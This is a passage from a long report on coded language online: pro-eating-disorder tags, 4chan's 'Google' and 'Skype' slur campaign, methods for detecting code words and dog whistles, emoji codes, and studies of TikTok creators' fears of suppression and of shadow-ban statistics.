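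Later evidence points the other way. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, compared discussions of dieting and eating disorders on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Twitter was the most lenient of the three. In 2.6 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023, the researchers found several large groups of accounts that promoted anorexia and mostly retweeted one another. Discussions on Reddit and TikTok dealt more with recovery. Reddit had banned forums promoting eating disorders in 2018, and TikTok blocks some searches. The researchers conclude that weak moderation lets harmful communities flourish.

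This study too compares sites that differ in many ways besides their moderation. The Reddit posts date from 2019 onwards, after the forums had closed, so they don't show where the members went. On TikTok, the search used known keywords and covered only the text accompanying the videos, so the better someone hid a harmful video, the less likely the researchers were to count it. The study is still a good reason to doubt that bans generally backfire. Instagram's ban failed to stop people from finding one another, a weaker conclusion than the headline's but much better supported.

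### What the researchers would have done instead

Chancellor and colleagues proposed that Instagram leave the tags searchable and put links to organisations that offer help on the results page. They also suggested that the search box show terms related to recovery, instead of more variants, when someone types a tag about anorexia. Neither study tested these ideas. Claire Mysko, who ran a social networking site for the US National Eating Disorders Association, had argued in 2012 that these groups gave people a sense of community, and that anyone who takes one away has to provide a positive alternative.

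Notices on search pages can miss people who already follow such accounts, because they don't need to search. When Gerrard browsed this material for her research, Pinterest began emailing her recommendations for more of it almost daily, even though its rules prohibited posts that promote eating disorders. She concluded that blocking searches mainly protects curious people who have not yet joined in.

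She also doubted that tags were a good way to study these communities. Of the 1,612 Instagram posts she coded by hand, only 561 had any hashtags. She had selected accounts whose profiles showed a connection with eating disorders, so the proportion may not hold for other accounts. But if it is roughly right, the 2.4 million tagged posts show how people changed their tags but leave out most of what these communities posted.

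### The same communities on TikTok

On TikTok, people also respell tags to talk about recovery. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) examined the same 14,816 TikTok posts as Lerman and colleagues. Among the 612 tags that appeared at least 30 times, they identified ten that seemed designed to avoid moderation. When they watched videos with the five most common of these, they often found encouragement and advice about getting better. TikTok blocked searches for other tags, but one it had not blocked led to many videos that glorified eating disorders.

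TikTok had also blocked searches for a mainstream recovery tag, which gives people in recovery a reason to misspell it, so a moderator can't treat a strange spelling as evidence of bad intent. The Instagram studies could not have detected such misspellings because the researchers had excluded recovery posts from the start.

A larger collection suggests that videos about recovery far outnumber those that promote eating disorders, at least among videos that researchers can find. For *Tied In on TikTok* (2026), Bickham, Chu and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to sort 43,040 videos about eating disorders. The model classified 22,425 as about recovery and 1,247 as promoting eating disorders. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, a third of the videos classified as promoting eating disorders didn't belong in that category, but the model had missed none that did. The study also found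 pairs of users who had exchanged comments hundreds of times, even though what people see on TikTok depends more on software than on friendship.

Videos that make up a small share of what people post can fill a large part of a vulnerable person's feed. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that TikTok's recommendations deliver over 4,000% more videos promoting eating disorders to people who have one than to people who don't.

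Many of these videos also carry their meaning outside the text. Shaveet and colleagues describe one with a picture of an empty bowl, a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" on the screen and a hashtag that has a common innocent use. Each would be unremarkable alone, so a program that checks the caption, picture and sound separately would find nothing wrong. A viewer who takes them in together understands that the empty bowl is the breakfast. Edit distance doesn't help detect such a video because nothing in it is misspelled.

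Detection software does better when it analyses images as well as text. *BigTokDetect* (Chu, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 2,200 TikTok videos that psychiatrists had labelled for signs of muscle dysmorphia, an obsession with being too small or insufficiently muscular. Combining text with other kinds of information improved detection by 5 to 15%, and the video was the most useful part. The gain may not apply to anorexia, which is a different condition with different imagery.

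Any such program still needs examples, and these go out of date. Korean pop stars seldom appeared in videos promoting eating disorders before the early 2020s but have since become common in them. An academic study of such material can take more than a year or two to reach publication. Shaveet and colleagues therefore propose a collection of videos that people would keep adding to. People recovering from eating disorders would contribute videos from their feeds and explain the references, and clinicians would judge whether the explained meaning promotes illness. The researchers are still building a prototype, and their earlier, smaller collection covers a single year.

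## Hateful codes made from ordinary words, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began using the names of technology companies as racial slurs. They spelled the names correctly, so looking for odd spellings did not help, and millions of people wrote the same names innocently every day. Researchers therefore looked at the words around each name. This works fairly well when a code word is out of place in its sentence, as "Skype" is in a sentence about deporting people, but much less well when an expression makes sense in both its ordinary and its hidden meaning.

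### Operation Google

On 22 September 2016, shortly after Google announced software that used machine learning to detect abusive comments, users of /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, responded with a plan called Operation Google. They would write "Google" instead of a slur for Black people and "Skype" instead of a slur for Jews, and spread the new words on sites such as Twitter. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, describes this as an attempt to poison the software. Software trained on posts that used "Google" as an insult might start to flag the company's name.

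A word list could not stop this. As with "accountant", a ban on "Google" would have hit mostly innocent posts, and users could have switched to another name. The code soon included Yahoo, Bing and Skittles, a brand of sweets. Even the odd-looking plural "skypes" did not prove that a post was using the code, because people also write that a relative "skypes" them every week.

The plan caught on quickly on 4chan but soon faded. On 22 September, "Google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. The burst was over by 26 September, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the two slurs didn't fall, perhaps because nobody on the board needed to hide them.

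The campaign's hashtags were rare on Twitter. The researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five of them. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of 3 million tweets, which suggests about 500 across the whole site. The researchers remarked that this didn't fit the amount of press coverage. But their count leaves out the larger number of people who used "Skype" as a slur without a hashtag.

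### Sorting coded tweets from ordinary ones

Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected over a million tweets containing one of the code words, posted between 23 September and 18 October 2016. They labelled randomly chosen tweets until they had 1,048 hateful ones and 951 harmless ones. A tweet counted as hateful only if it attacked a group, so one warning a racist that everybody now knew what "skypes" and "googles" meant counted as harmless. Hateful use peaked around 4 October, more than a week after the burst on 4chan had died down.

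The researchers then trained a simple classifier that gave each word a weight and ignored word order. On tweets held back from training, it was right 79.4% of the time. It caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones.

The hateful tweets tended to include terms such as "gas", "white", "#MAGA" and the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names. Even the strongest clue, "#MAGA", had a correlation of only 0.149 with hatefulness, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was also a slogan of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, so a supporter who tweeted about a Skype call could have received a higher score than someone else who wrote the same thing.

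This classifier only worked on code words that the researchers already knew. They left the discovery of new ones for later work.

### Finding a code word by its neighbours

A program can look for unreported code words by comparing how different communities use the same word. It relies on the surrounding words, as did the programs that traced Chinese nicknames back to names.

The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In a simplified example with invented figures, the program counts only two neighbours, "call" and "deport". In ordinary posts, "Skype" appears near "call" 40 times and never near "deport", so its vector is (40, 0). In posts from an extremist group, it appears near "call" 10 times and near "deport" 30 times, so its vector is (10, 30).

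The program then compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which here is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the words share no neighbours. If "WhatsApp" has the vector (20, 0), its cosine with "Skype" is 1 in the ordinary posts but 0.32 in the extremist ones. If "immigrants" has the vector (0, 50) in the extremist posts, its cosine with "Skype" there is 0.95. "Skype" is suspect because the extremist posts use it like the name of a group of people, while the ordinary posts use it like the name of an app.

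Real systems usually learn the numbers instead of counting. They start with a few hundred random numbers for each word and adjust them over a huge number of sentences until each word's vector predicts the words around it well. The numbers from two separately trained models don't correspond, so researchers compare lists of the words whose vectors are closest to a given word's in each model.

Taylor, Peignon and Chen's *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) built separate word vectors from ordinary tweets and from material from a network of accounts around two white supremacist websites. One set of vectors used grammatically connected words instead of nearby ones, such as the verb that a noun is the object of. In the ordinary tweets, the words most similar to "skypes" were WhatsApp, Line, Snapchat and iMessage. In the extremist material, they were "cockroaches",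 "facebook", "animals" and an outdated word for Black people.

To find new codes, Taylor and colleagues started with known slurs and gathered words that were used in similar ways. They kept those that were more frequent in the extremist material than in ordinary tweets. A word counted as a strong candidate if at least one of its five nearest words was a known slur. This method produced 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones.

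The researchers tested the result indirectly. They chose eight suspect words and two control words by hand and asked about 50 people to rate posts containing them, without explaining any hidden meanings. The majority's ratings usually matched the correct answers. Readers can evidently recognise many unfamiliar codes from context, but the test is little help in estimating how many of the program's 317 candidates were real codes.

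Giving each word a single vector also mixes its meanings. On a drug forum, posts about frozen water can obscure the ones in which "ice" means methamphetamine. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, avoided this by starting from sentences. They took posts that named a drug openly, blanked out the name, and had BERT, a language model from Google, predict the missing word. If no known drug name was among its top five predictions, they discarded the sentence. A phrase like "former ___ addict" passes, but "Why is it so hard to find ___?" doesn't, since "jobs" or "him" would fit just as well.

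They then scored each word in BERT's vocabulary by adding up its probabilities of filling each remaining gap. A word with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in three sentences would score 0.6. They treated the highest-scoring words that weren't already on the list of drug names as suspected euphemisms. A second program used the sentences in which a euphemism appeared to predict which drug it stood for.

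| Topic | Posts | Correct among top 10 suggestions | Correct among top 100 | Meaning right at first guess | First guess by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sex | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

These were the best results of any method the researchers compared, but they slightly understate the program's performance because the reference lists, one of which came from the US Drug Enforcement Administration, were incomplete. Zhu and colleagues judged that only five of ten drug suggestions counted as mistakes were actually wrong. A moderator could use such a ranking to find words to investigate, but not to decide which ones to ban.

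The posts may also have been easier than real algospeak, because their writers may not have been hiding anything. "Pot" may simply have been their usual word. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who kept writing "marijuana" on a drug forum might well be suspected of being an undercover police officer.

Hate speech was harder for the method, which produced many false matches in early experiments with racial slurs. The researchers suspected this was because people use slurs loosely and swap them with general swear words, while "pot" always refers to the same drug. Newer phrases can be used just as loosely. The ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, describes one that gained ground in 2025, "Jew daycare". Some people use it to attack women who go out to work, and others to suggest that Jews control society in general.

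### Dog whistles and deniability

"Skypes" is easy to recognise as code in a sentence about deportation, because an app can't be deported. A good dog whistle makes sense in its sentence with either its ordinary or its coded meaning. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley attacked the "cosmopolitan elite". Many listeners would have thought he meant worldly, well-travelled people, while others heard an attack on Jews.

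On one account, a listener works out the hidden meaning from the words and a guess about what sort of person is speaking. Someone who doesn't make that connection takes the words literally. This gives the speaker deniability, because they can tell anyone who objects that they meant only the ordinary sense, which is sometimes true. A program that reads one post at a time has little evidence to use, because the hidden meaning depends partly on who wrote the post.

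A dog whistle can lose its deniability. In 1988 a television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape while on temporary release. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. In congressional speeches, Horton's name was at first associated with very conservative speakers, then quickly with more liberal ones, and it stopped working as a dog whistle.

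Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could identify their hidden meanings. When they asked only what an expression meant, 8.5% of the answers included the hidden meaning. When they also defined "dog whistle" and asked what each expression "secretly" meant, 54.3% did. So the model had often learned the hidden meaning in training but usually gave it only when asked for it directly. It did better with expressions from politics than with those from the internet.

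They also filled 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, and scored them for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used tool from Google and its Jigsaw unit. The versions with dog whistles scored lowest. More surprisingly, those with slurs scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. Perspective may not have recognised some slurs as referring to people, in which case an old slur could get past it for the same reason as a new code.

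Later models did better. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on 100 sentences. Half contained a dog whistle, a quarter used the same kind of word innocently, and a quarter contained no such word. Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly judged whether there was a dog whistle 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for members of the public recruited online. Both models and people found it harder to explain the dog whistle. The best model at this, Google's Gemini, was right 73.5% of the time even after seeing examples, and people were right 47.3% of the time.

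People who use these expressions would presumably also have beaten the online recruits, so the result doesn't show that the models outperform a dog whistle's intended audience. The researchers had also discarded the few sentences whose meaning they couldn't agree on, which may be the ones where deniability works best.

Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by giving the models the word and its coded meaning. GPT-4 was best at picking out the coded uses. They used this method, which only works for dog whistles that someone already knows, to build a collection of 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and the US Congress.

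Newer models still have difficulty with ordinary words used in new senses. GPT-5.4 did in tests by Firoozfar and colleagues, although the test posts contained many kinds of algospeak, not just hateful codes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A test in which half the sentences contain a dog whistle can make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a real platform. Suppose that people use a word 100,000 times and that 1% of those uses are coded. A detector catches 90% of the coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 of the 1,000 coded uses and 4,950 of the 99,000 innocent ones, so only about 15% of its 5,850 flags are right.

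The next table keeps the same invented detector and the same 100,000 uses, and changes only the share that are coded.

| Share of uses that are coded | Coded uses flagged | Innocent uses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 40% | 36,000 | 3,000 | 92% |

The classifier that Magu and colleagues built to detect coded uses of "Skype" and "Google" wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless tweets. If 1% of uses were coded, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

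Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the platform does with the flagged posts. If it deletes them all, it removes 4,950 innocent posts. If it sends them to moderators, roughly one in every six or seven posts they read will be coded, instead of one in a hundred. Some of the innocent posts will come from people the code insults. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "goy", an ordinary Yiddish word for someone who isn't Jewish, which antisemites have adopted as a signal to one another.

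A detector can also avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. For *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) trained a classifier on tweets that other researchers had collected by keyword and published in 2017. Only 5.8% of these tweets were hate speech, and most of the rest were offensive but not hateful. The classifier was 89% accurate on test data from the same source. But when Wong ran it on five years of tweets, with 10,000 a month from New Zealand and another 10,000 a month from the United States, it found no hate speech.

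A version of the classifier first trained on 50,000 New Zealand tweets did find cases in a larger sample from across the country, between 486 and 588 a year. The number hardly changed over a period that began before the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, so it is unclear how well the classifier tracked real hatred.

### From 4chan to ordinary feeds

The share of coded uses is much higher when researchers choose their search terms carefully. *Lexical laundering* (2026), by Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, draws on a search of more than 15 platforms for about 1,000 keywords linked to antisemitism. Between 30 and 50% of the matches were relevant. A purpose-built language model then sorted the matches and classified about 305,000 posts from September 2025 to March 2026 as antisemitic.

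The model scored 0.87 on F1 when checked against posts that people had labelled. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful posts caught, and would be 0.87 if both were 87%. This is a good result, but it applies only to posts that contained one of the keywords, because the model never received posts whose only codes were missing from the list.

Benzoni studies how slang coined on 4chan reaches people who have never visited it. The most openly hateful words hardly spread. Nearly three quarters of the uses of antisemitic insults formed with a homophobic suffix were on 4chan. "Gorillion", an invented number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, is harder for outsiders to recognise. It circulated on forums at a steady rate for years, then surged in October 2023 as the war in Gaza began. Almost all the growth was on X, while use on 4chan stayed about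 the same.

"Goyslop" spread further. It came from a conspiracy theory that Jews deliberately feed everyone else unhealthy processed food. Health and wellness creators took it up, and one used it in 37 videos in six months. James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, used it at a campaign event to describe school meals. When challenged, he first said he didn't know what it meant, then said he had used it because it was funny. He has denied being antisemitic.

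The ending "-maxxing", which means trying to get as much of something as possible, has spread the furthest. It began on forums for incels, men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner, and has become everyday slang for self-improvement. Extremists now attach it to their own words, so it can appear in posts about skincare and in posts about the Holocaust.

Benzoni calls this process lexical laundering and argues that the words keep their original meaning for insiders as they spread, but his own evidence is mixed. Many people who say "goyslop" seem to mean only junk food or bad television, and one X user complained that the word had become so popular that it had lost its original meaning. Their usage looks more like ordinary semantic drift than a hidden message.

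This makes moderation harder even if the number of antisemitic posts stays the same. When a word spreads from a forum where 40% of its uses are coded to a public where 1% are, the share of correct flags from the detector in the table falls from 92% to 15%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Benzoni argues that software that compares meanings will fail too, because the use of a successful coded word closely resembles normal talk about food or wellness. He doesn't report a test of this, and his own model's score suggests that software can still help considerably once people know which words to check.

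He recommends tracking how words spread instead of adding to lists. If a word that has stayed on fringe forums for years suddenly becomes common elsewhere, moderators could take that as a warning. This method would have flagged both "gorillion" and "goyslop", but it might also flag plenty of harmless slang.

4chan supplied about a quarter of the antisemitic posts in the collection, but the researchers had kept only a fifth of what they gathered there, and Benzoni estimates 4chan's true share at nearer 60%. Comparisons between platforms are rough because access to data differs. Still, "goyslop" spread through creators talking about nutrition, whereas Operation Google barely reached Twitter in 2016 despite having a plan, a date and a set of hashtags.

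### Emoji

Emoji can work as code as easily as words can, and they often appear with less surrounding text to help a reader or a program work out what they mean. Ordinary creators also use emoji to avoid moderation, so an odd emoji doesn't prove that a post is hateful.

VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) describes a video that a local politician from the far-right German party AfD shared on Instagram in February 2026. The video's text asked whether "an Austrian painter", meaning Adolf Hitler, had been right that elites drink the blood of children. A juice box emoji appeared next to the reference to an "elite". "Juice" sounds like "Jews" in English, and the claim about children's blood is a centuries-old lie about them. Readers who know the pun and the lie will understand the message, though it names neither Hitler nor Jews.

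Language models have had trouble recognizing such symbols. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary, but the triple parentheses were the only symbol among them. In a small trial, GPT-4 connected a set of heart emoji with the women's suffrage movement and missed their newer use as a sign of hostility to transgender people. People often put emoji like these in their screen names and profiles, where a program that checks only posts won't detect them.

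The television drama *Adolescence* brought emoji codes to a much wider audience in 2025. In one scene, a boy explains to his father, a detective, what the emoji in his schoolmates' Instagram comments mean. People then argued over how widely teenagers really used emoji that way. A fictional scene can't show how common the codes are, which matters to anyone using it as a guide. If only one in a hundred teenagers who post a particular heart means anything by its colour, a parent or a filter that reacts to every such heart will nearly always be wrong.

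Some codes are easier for outsiders to guess because they rely on familiar stereotypes. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) examines comments on a Daily Mail TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, in which Musk made an arm gesture that many people likened to a Nazi salute. Two researchers sorted comments by hand and found that commenters used a taco to stand for Hispanic people, and a gorilla or a watermelon for Black people. The researchers chose the video because it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days, so the sample can't show how common such comments are on TikTok as a whole. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly, which helped newcomers join in but also revealed the meanings to any moderator reading the thread.

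## TikTok users and the fear of hidden suppression, 2019 to 2026

Far-right commenters used emoji to disguise insults, but many of the TikTok creators who write in code are disguising words that TikTok's published rules allow. They teach sex education, review books or talk about surviving abuse, and they expect TikTok's software to hide their videos if they use the ordinary words. Nobody outside the company can easily check whether they are right.

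### How "unalive" spread

"Unalive" is much older than the moderation software people now use it to evade. Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) cites the preface to a Scottish songbook of 1812, which uses it as an adjective meaning "unmoved". The verb meaning "kill" is recent and began as a joke about avoiding that word. The earliest example Grammarphobia found is from a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool plans to "unalive" a villain and explains that he can't say "the k-word" out loud.

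The joke spread through memes and Deadpool comics. Adam Aleksic told WILL that a 2018 meme from the gaming platform Roblox remixed the joke, and that people who discussed mental health on TikTok then adopted it to share their stories. Grammarphobia's first TikTok example of "unalive" dates from 10 January 2021. The American Dialect Society chose the word as its Euphemism of the Year for 2021.

Merriam-Webster's entry for *unalive* traces the verb to video platforms such as TikTok, although the cartoon came eight years earlier. Both origins could be right if TikTok users gave an existing joke a practical purpose.

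By 2024 people were using "unalive" where there was no filter to avoid. Middle-school teachers told Aleksic that pupils were handing in essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself". A placard at the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle said that Kurt Cobain, the singer of Nirvana, had "un-alived himself". Aleksic thinks pupils use the word because it makes death easier to talk about, as "passed away" does for their grandparents. Others use it for fun, as in a Merriam-Webster example about a grandmother who "almost unalived me" over some forgotten bread. Because of these uses, the word alone is no longer good evidence that someone is trying to evade moderation.

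### Writing for the feed

Most views on TikTok come from the For You feed, where software picks videos for each user, often from accounts the user doesn't follow. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) point out in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that a video's reach therefore depends only loosely on its creator's follower count. On a service that mainly shows people posts from accounts they follow, a creator with 100,000 followers can count on some of them seeing each post. TikTok says it chooses videos for the feed based on how likely each user is to interact with them.

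Each video starts without an audience, and TikTok's software has to select it before anyone can watch it. If a video does badly, the creator can change only a few things in the next one, such as the length, the opening and the words. In April 2022 the journalist Taylor Lorenz wrote that the pandemic had pushed more people to express themselves online and so made automated moderation more important. In the article, which is quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak* (2022), she called the resulting coded language a new form of the Aesopian language once used in Russia.

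TikTok can also enforce its rules through the feed, by demoting a video instead of removing it. The feed might also show a video to fewer people without anyone at TikTok deciding that it should. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, explain that if viewers react badly to videos by LGBTQ+ creators, the software may learn to show fewer videos like them. Users tend to use "the algorithm" for both the software that recommends videos and the software that removes them.

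### What 19 creators told interviewers

To find people to interview, researchers compiled the list of 70 coded terms that Fillies and Paschke later sorted into classes. In June 2022 they searched TikTok for each term and chose up to ten videos that used it in its coded sense. They wrote to 198 of the creators, and 19 agreed to talk. These 19 had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers, and most lived in the United States.

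Three of the 70 searches, two for puns on "suicide" and one for a respelling of "weed", produced no videos. TikTok showed a reminder of its rules or a crisis helpline number instead, so it clearly knew those codes already. That doesn't prove it also removed or demoted videos containing them. In 2012, for example, Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags but still let people post them.

The creators had mostly learned algospeak by trial and error or by copying others. Nearly all believed that TikTok scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, so they disguised words there and often spoke normally. Some suspected that it also scanned speech. A pole dancer said TikTok had deleted the sound from a video after they named a sex toy in it, and a sex educator had started whispering "vulva". A few creators added words instead of disguising them, labelling videos of people in revealing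 clothes "fake body" because they believed the software would then not count them as nudity.

Many creators complained that the software ignored context. When one who made educational videos about sexual assault spelled out "harassment" in a video, TikTok removed it as harassment or bullying, but it left the word alone when the creator disguised it. TikTok also removed another creator's video that joked about flicking "the Chicago bean", a large sculpture. A sex educator said TikTok had removed a diagram of a vulva while leaving up hate speech and explicit videos. A creator who comments on social issues said a video mentioning "gay" and "trans" reached the For You feed only on the eleventh attempt, after heavy use of algospeak.

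The eleventh attempt is weak evidence that the disguise worked. If the feed shows one upload in ten to a wide audience, whatever the video says, a creator who keeps rewording and reposting the same video will need ten attempts on average and will naturally credit the last wording. The "harassment" case is stronger, because TikTok named the rule it was applying and the video plainly didn't break it.

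All 19 interviewees had used algospeak, so the interviews can't show how many creators manage without it. One, who had talked openly about abortion rights, was surprised to find others using codes for the subject, saying, "I was like, you really think that they're checking that?"

Most thought that algospeak worked but didn't expect any one code to last. Several had noticed TikTok starting to detect terms such as "seggs", and they thought new words lasted longer than respellings. Some had switched to emoji and gestures, such as a bent wrist for "gay". Each change makes the codes harder to understand for viewers who haven't followed them from the start.

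### Play, allegiance and emoji

TikTok creators also disguise words for reasons other than fear of moderation. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that creators most often disguised words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sex, but that the habit had spread to posts that TikTok was unlikely to moderate. In those posts, creators used disguised words to show off their creativity, comment on society or signal a political allegiance.

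Calhoun explains in Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, that creators avoided the word "white" because of a widespread belief that talking about race is harmful. They instead wrote "blank google doc", "8.5x11" (the size of American printer paper) or a toilet roll emoji. One substitute would have been enough to get past a filter, but people kept inventing new ones because finding another white object was funny.

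Other codes also express an opinion, as when someone writes "Isnotreal" rather than "Isr--l" to hide the word "Israel" from a simple filter. Codes can mark membership in a group too. Lesbian users began calling themselves "le dollar bean" after TikTok's text-to-speech voice misread "le$bean" that way in a lesbian couple's video. Hughes and colleagues found people disguising words even on Tumblr, which, by their account, doesn't monitor text.

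In Calhoun and Fawcett's study, the creators who expressed the most fear of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. An asterisk in the middle of a word may be a joke or a precaution, depending on who posts it.

Emoji codes are just as mixed. The corn emoji stands for "porn" and the grape emoji for "rape" because the words rhyme in English, which doesn't help a viewer who speaks another language. The watermelon stands for Palestine because a slice has the red, green, white and black of the Palestinian flag. Israel banned the display of that flag from the 1967 war until 1993, and the fruit became a symbol of protest. The emoji reached keyboards in 2015 and people soon used it in posts about Palestine, according to Hughes and colleagues. Some may want to avoid moderation software or hostile searches, while others are showing support. In the comments on the Daily Mail's video of Elon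 Musk, the same emoji was a racist insult, so a program that looks only for the emoji can't distinguish support from abuse.

People misread these codes too. Julia Fox's unsympathetic reply to a post about "mascara" shows that missing a code can hurt someone who is describing abuse. More often, viewers don't know what the term means. The comedian Alex Pearlman began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about Epstein on one day in August 2025. He told the BBC, in an article republished by The Star, that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant.

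### The platforms' denials and their records

YouTube told the BBC that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok said much the same. All three companies said that they remove or suppress only posts that break their published rules, and that they always tell the user. These statements are hard to reconcile with the German broadcasters' 2022 finding that TikTok apparently filtered at least 20 words. The BBC also listed several cases in which platforms had interfered with what people could see.

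| Platform | What came to light | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2019 | Leaked documents told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+ | A "blunt" measure against bullying, no longer in place |
| TikTok, 2019 | Leaked policies banned "controversial" live streams that criticised governments | Not meant for the US market |
| TikTok, 2023 | Staff could make chosen videos go viral with a "heating" button | Admitted it, but didn't tell the BBC whether it still does this |
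| Facebook and Instagram, from October 2023 | The BBC and Human Rights Watch found systematic restriction of Palestinian users and posts supporting their rights | Meta said it makes mistakes but denied deliberate suppression |
| Meta, 2023 to 2025 | It reduced the spread of political posts | Did so openly, then reversed the policy |

These cases are good reason to distrust a general denial. Pearlman reasons that a company with a "heater button" must also have a "cooler button". But none of the cases in the table involves a list of forbidden words. Moderators who hid users for being disabled would have hidden them however they spelled "disabled", so algospeak would not have protected them.

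The BBC also gives a reason to doubt that word choice matters much. Videos about Epstein and Gaza are easy to find, and if TikTok wanted to limit talk of murder, it could have suppressed "unalive" by now. This argument is weaker if TikTok treats the word differently depending on context, for example by allowing "unalive" in a book review but demoting it in a video about suicide.

### What users report

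Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 British TikTok users who had posted at least once. Of these, 12.8% said TikTok had removed some of their content, and 14.1% said it had suppressed some. Users can see when content is removed, but respondents had to judge for themselves whether it had been suppressed. The questionnaire gave a video with very few views as an example of a possible sign of suppression.

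| Ethnic group | Respondents | Reported removal | Reported suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black respondents reported removals about as often as white respondents did, but reported suppression more often. TikTok may be hiding posts that it doesn't remove, or people who have heard that TikTok is biased may be quicker to see bias in a low view count. The groups are also small. Nine Black respondents reported suppression, and five or six would have if their rate had matched that of white respondents.

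Disabled users reported more removals than others did, even after Ungless and colleagues accounted for who had posted on controversial subjects. But these reports don't show whether the videos broke a rule. Half of the men who reported removals said the removed content included material some people might find offensive.

The researchers also asked why TikTok might remove or suppress posts that break no rule. Respondents agreed most strongly with the suggestion that other users had reported the post. If the respondents are right, algospeak is little use in such cases, because a hostile viewer who understands "le$bean" can report it as easily as "lesbian".

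Most respondents posted no more than three times a month, so the survey provides little evidence about people who earn their living from views. Someone who posts every day has more chances to have a video removed and to see a week of low views that looks like a penalty.

### An audit of 67 political accounts

In a representative US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, people most often diagnosed their own shadow ban from a drop in likes, views or similar figures. Researchers and campaigners often do something similar on a larger scale when they compare the figures for two political sides. Ibrahim and Girmay's July 2026 audit shows that such comparisons can easily go wrong.

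The researchers chose 67 accounts on opposing sides of three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded the view counts of the accounts' recent videos every hour, producing 556,946 records of 2,753 videos. The researchers measured each video's reach as views per 1,000 followers of the account.

In a comparison of all the hourly records on Israel and Palestine, pro-Palestinian videos seemed to have less reach. The gap was small, but its *p*-value was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷, which looks like overwhelming proof of a shadow ban. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the sides didn't really differ.

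But the calculation treats every hourly record as a separate piece of evidence. If a video has 50,000 views at noon, it will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, and the second figure adds almost no information. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. If each video has *m* records and the correlation between them is *r*, together they carry only as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent records. The videos about the three subjects had an average of 184 records each, with a correlation of 0.98. The formula gives 184 / (1 + 183 × 0.98), or about 1.02, so a week of hourly records for a video carried about as much information as a single record.

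Videos from the same account also resemble each other, and the researchers had sorted whole accounts into sides. They therefore compared accounts by the median reach of their videos on the subject. This left 25 accounts for Israel and Palestine and 31 for Trump, and the gap disappeared. In a random pair with one account from each side, the pro-Israeli account would have the greater reach about 53% of the time, and the pro-Trump account about 54%. Chance could easily explain both results (*p* = 0.81 and 0.71).

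To check the two methods, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times. Because these sides were meaningless, a sound test should find a difference about 5% of the time. Comparing accounts found one 4% of the time, and comparing hourly records found one 95% of the time.

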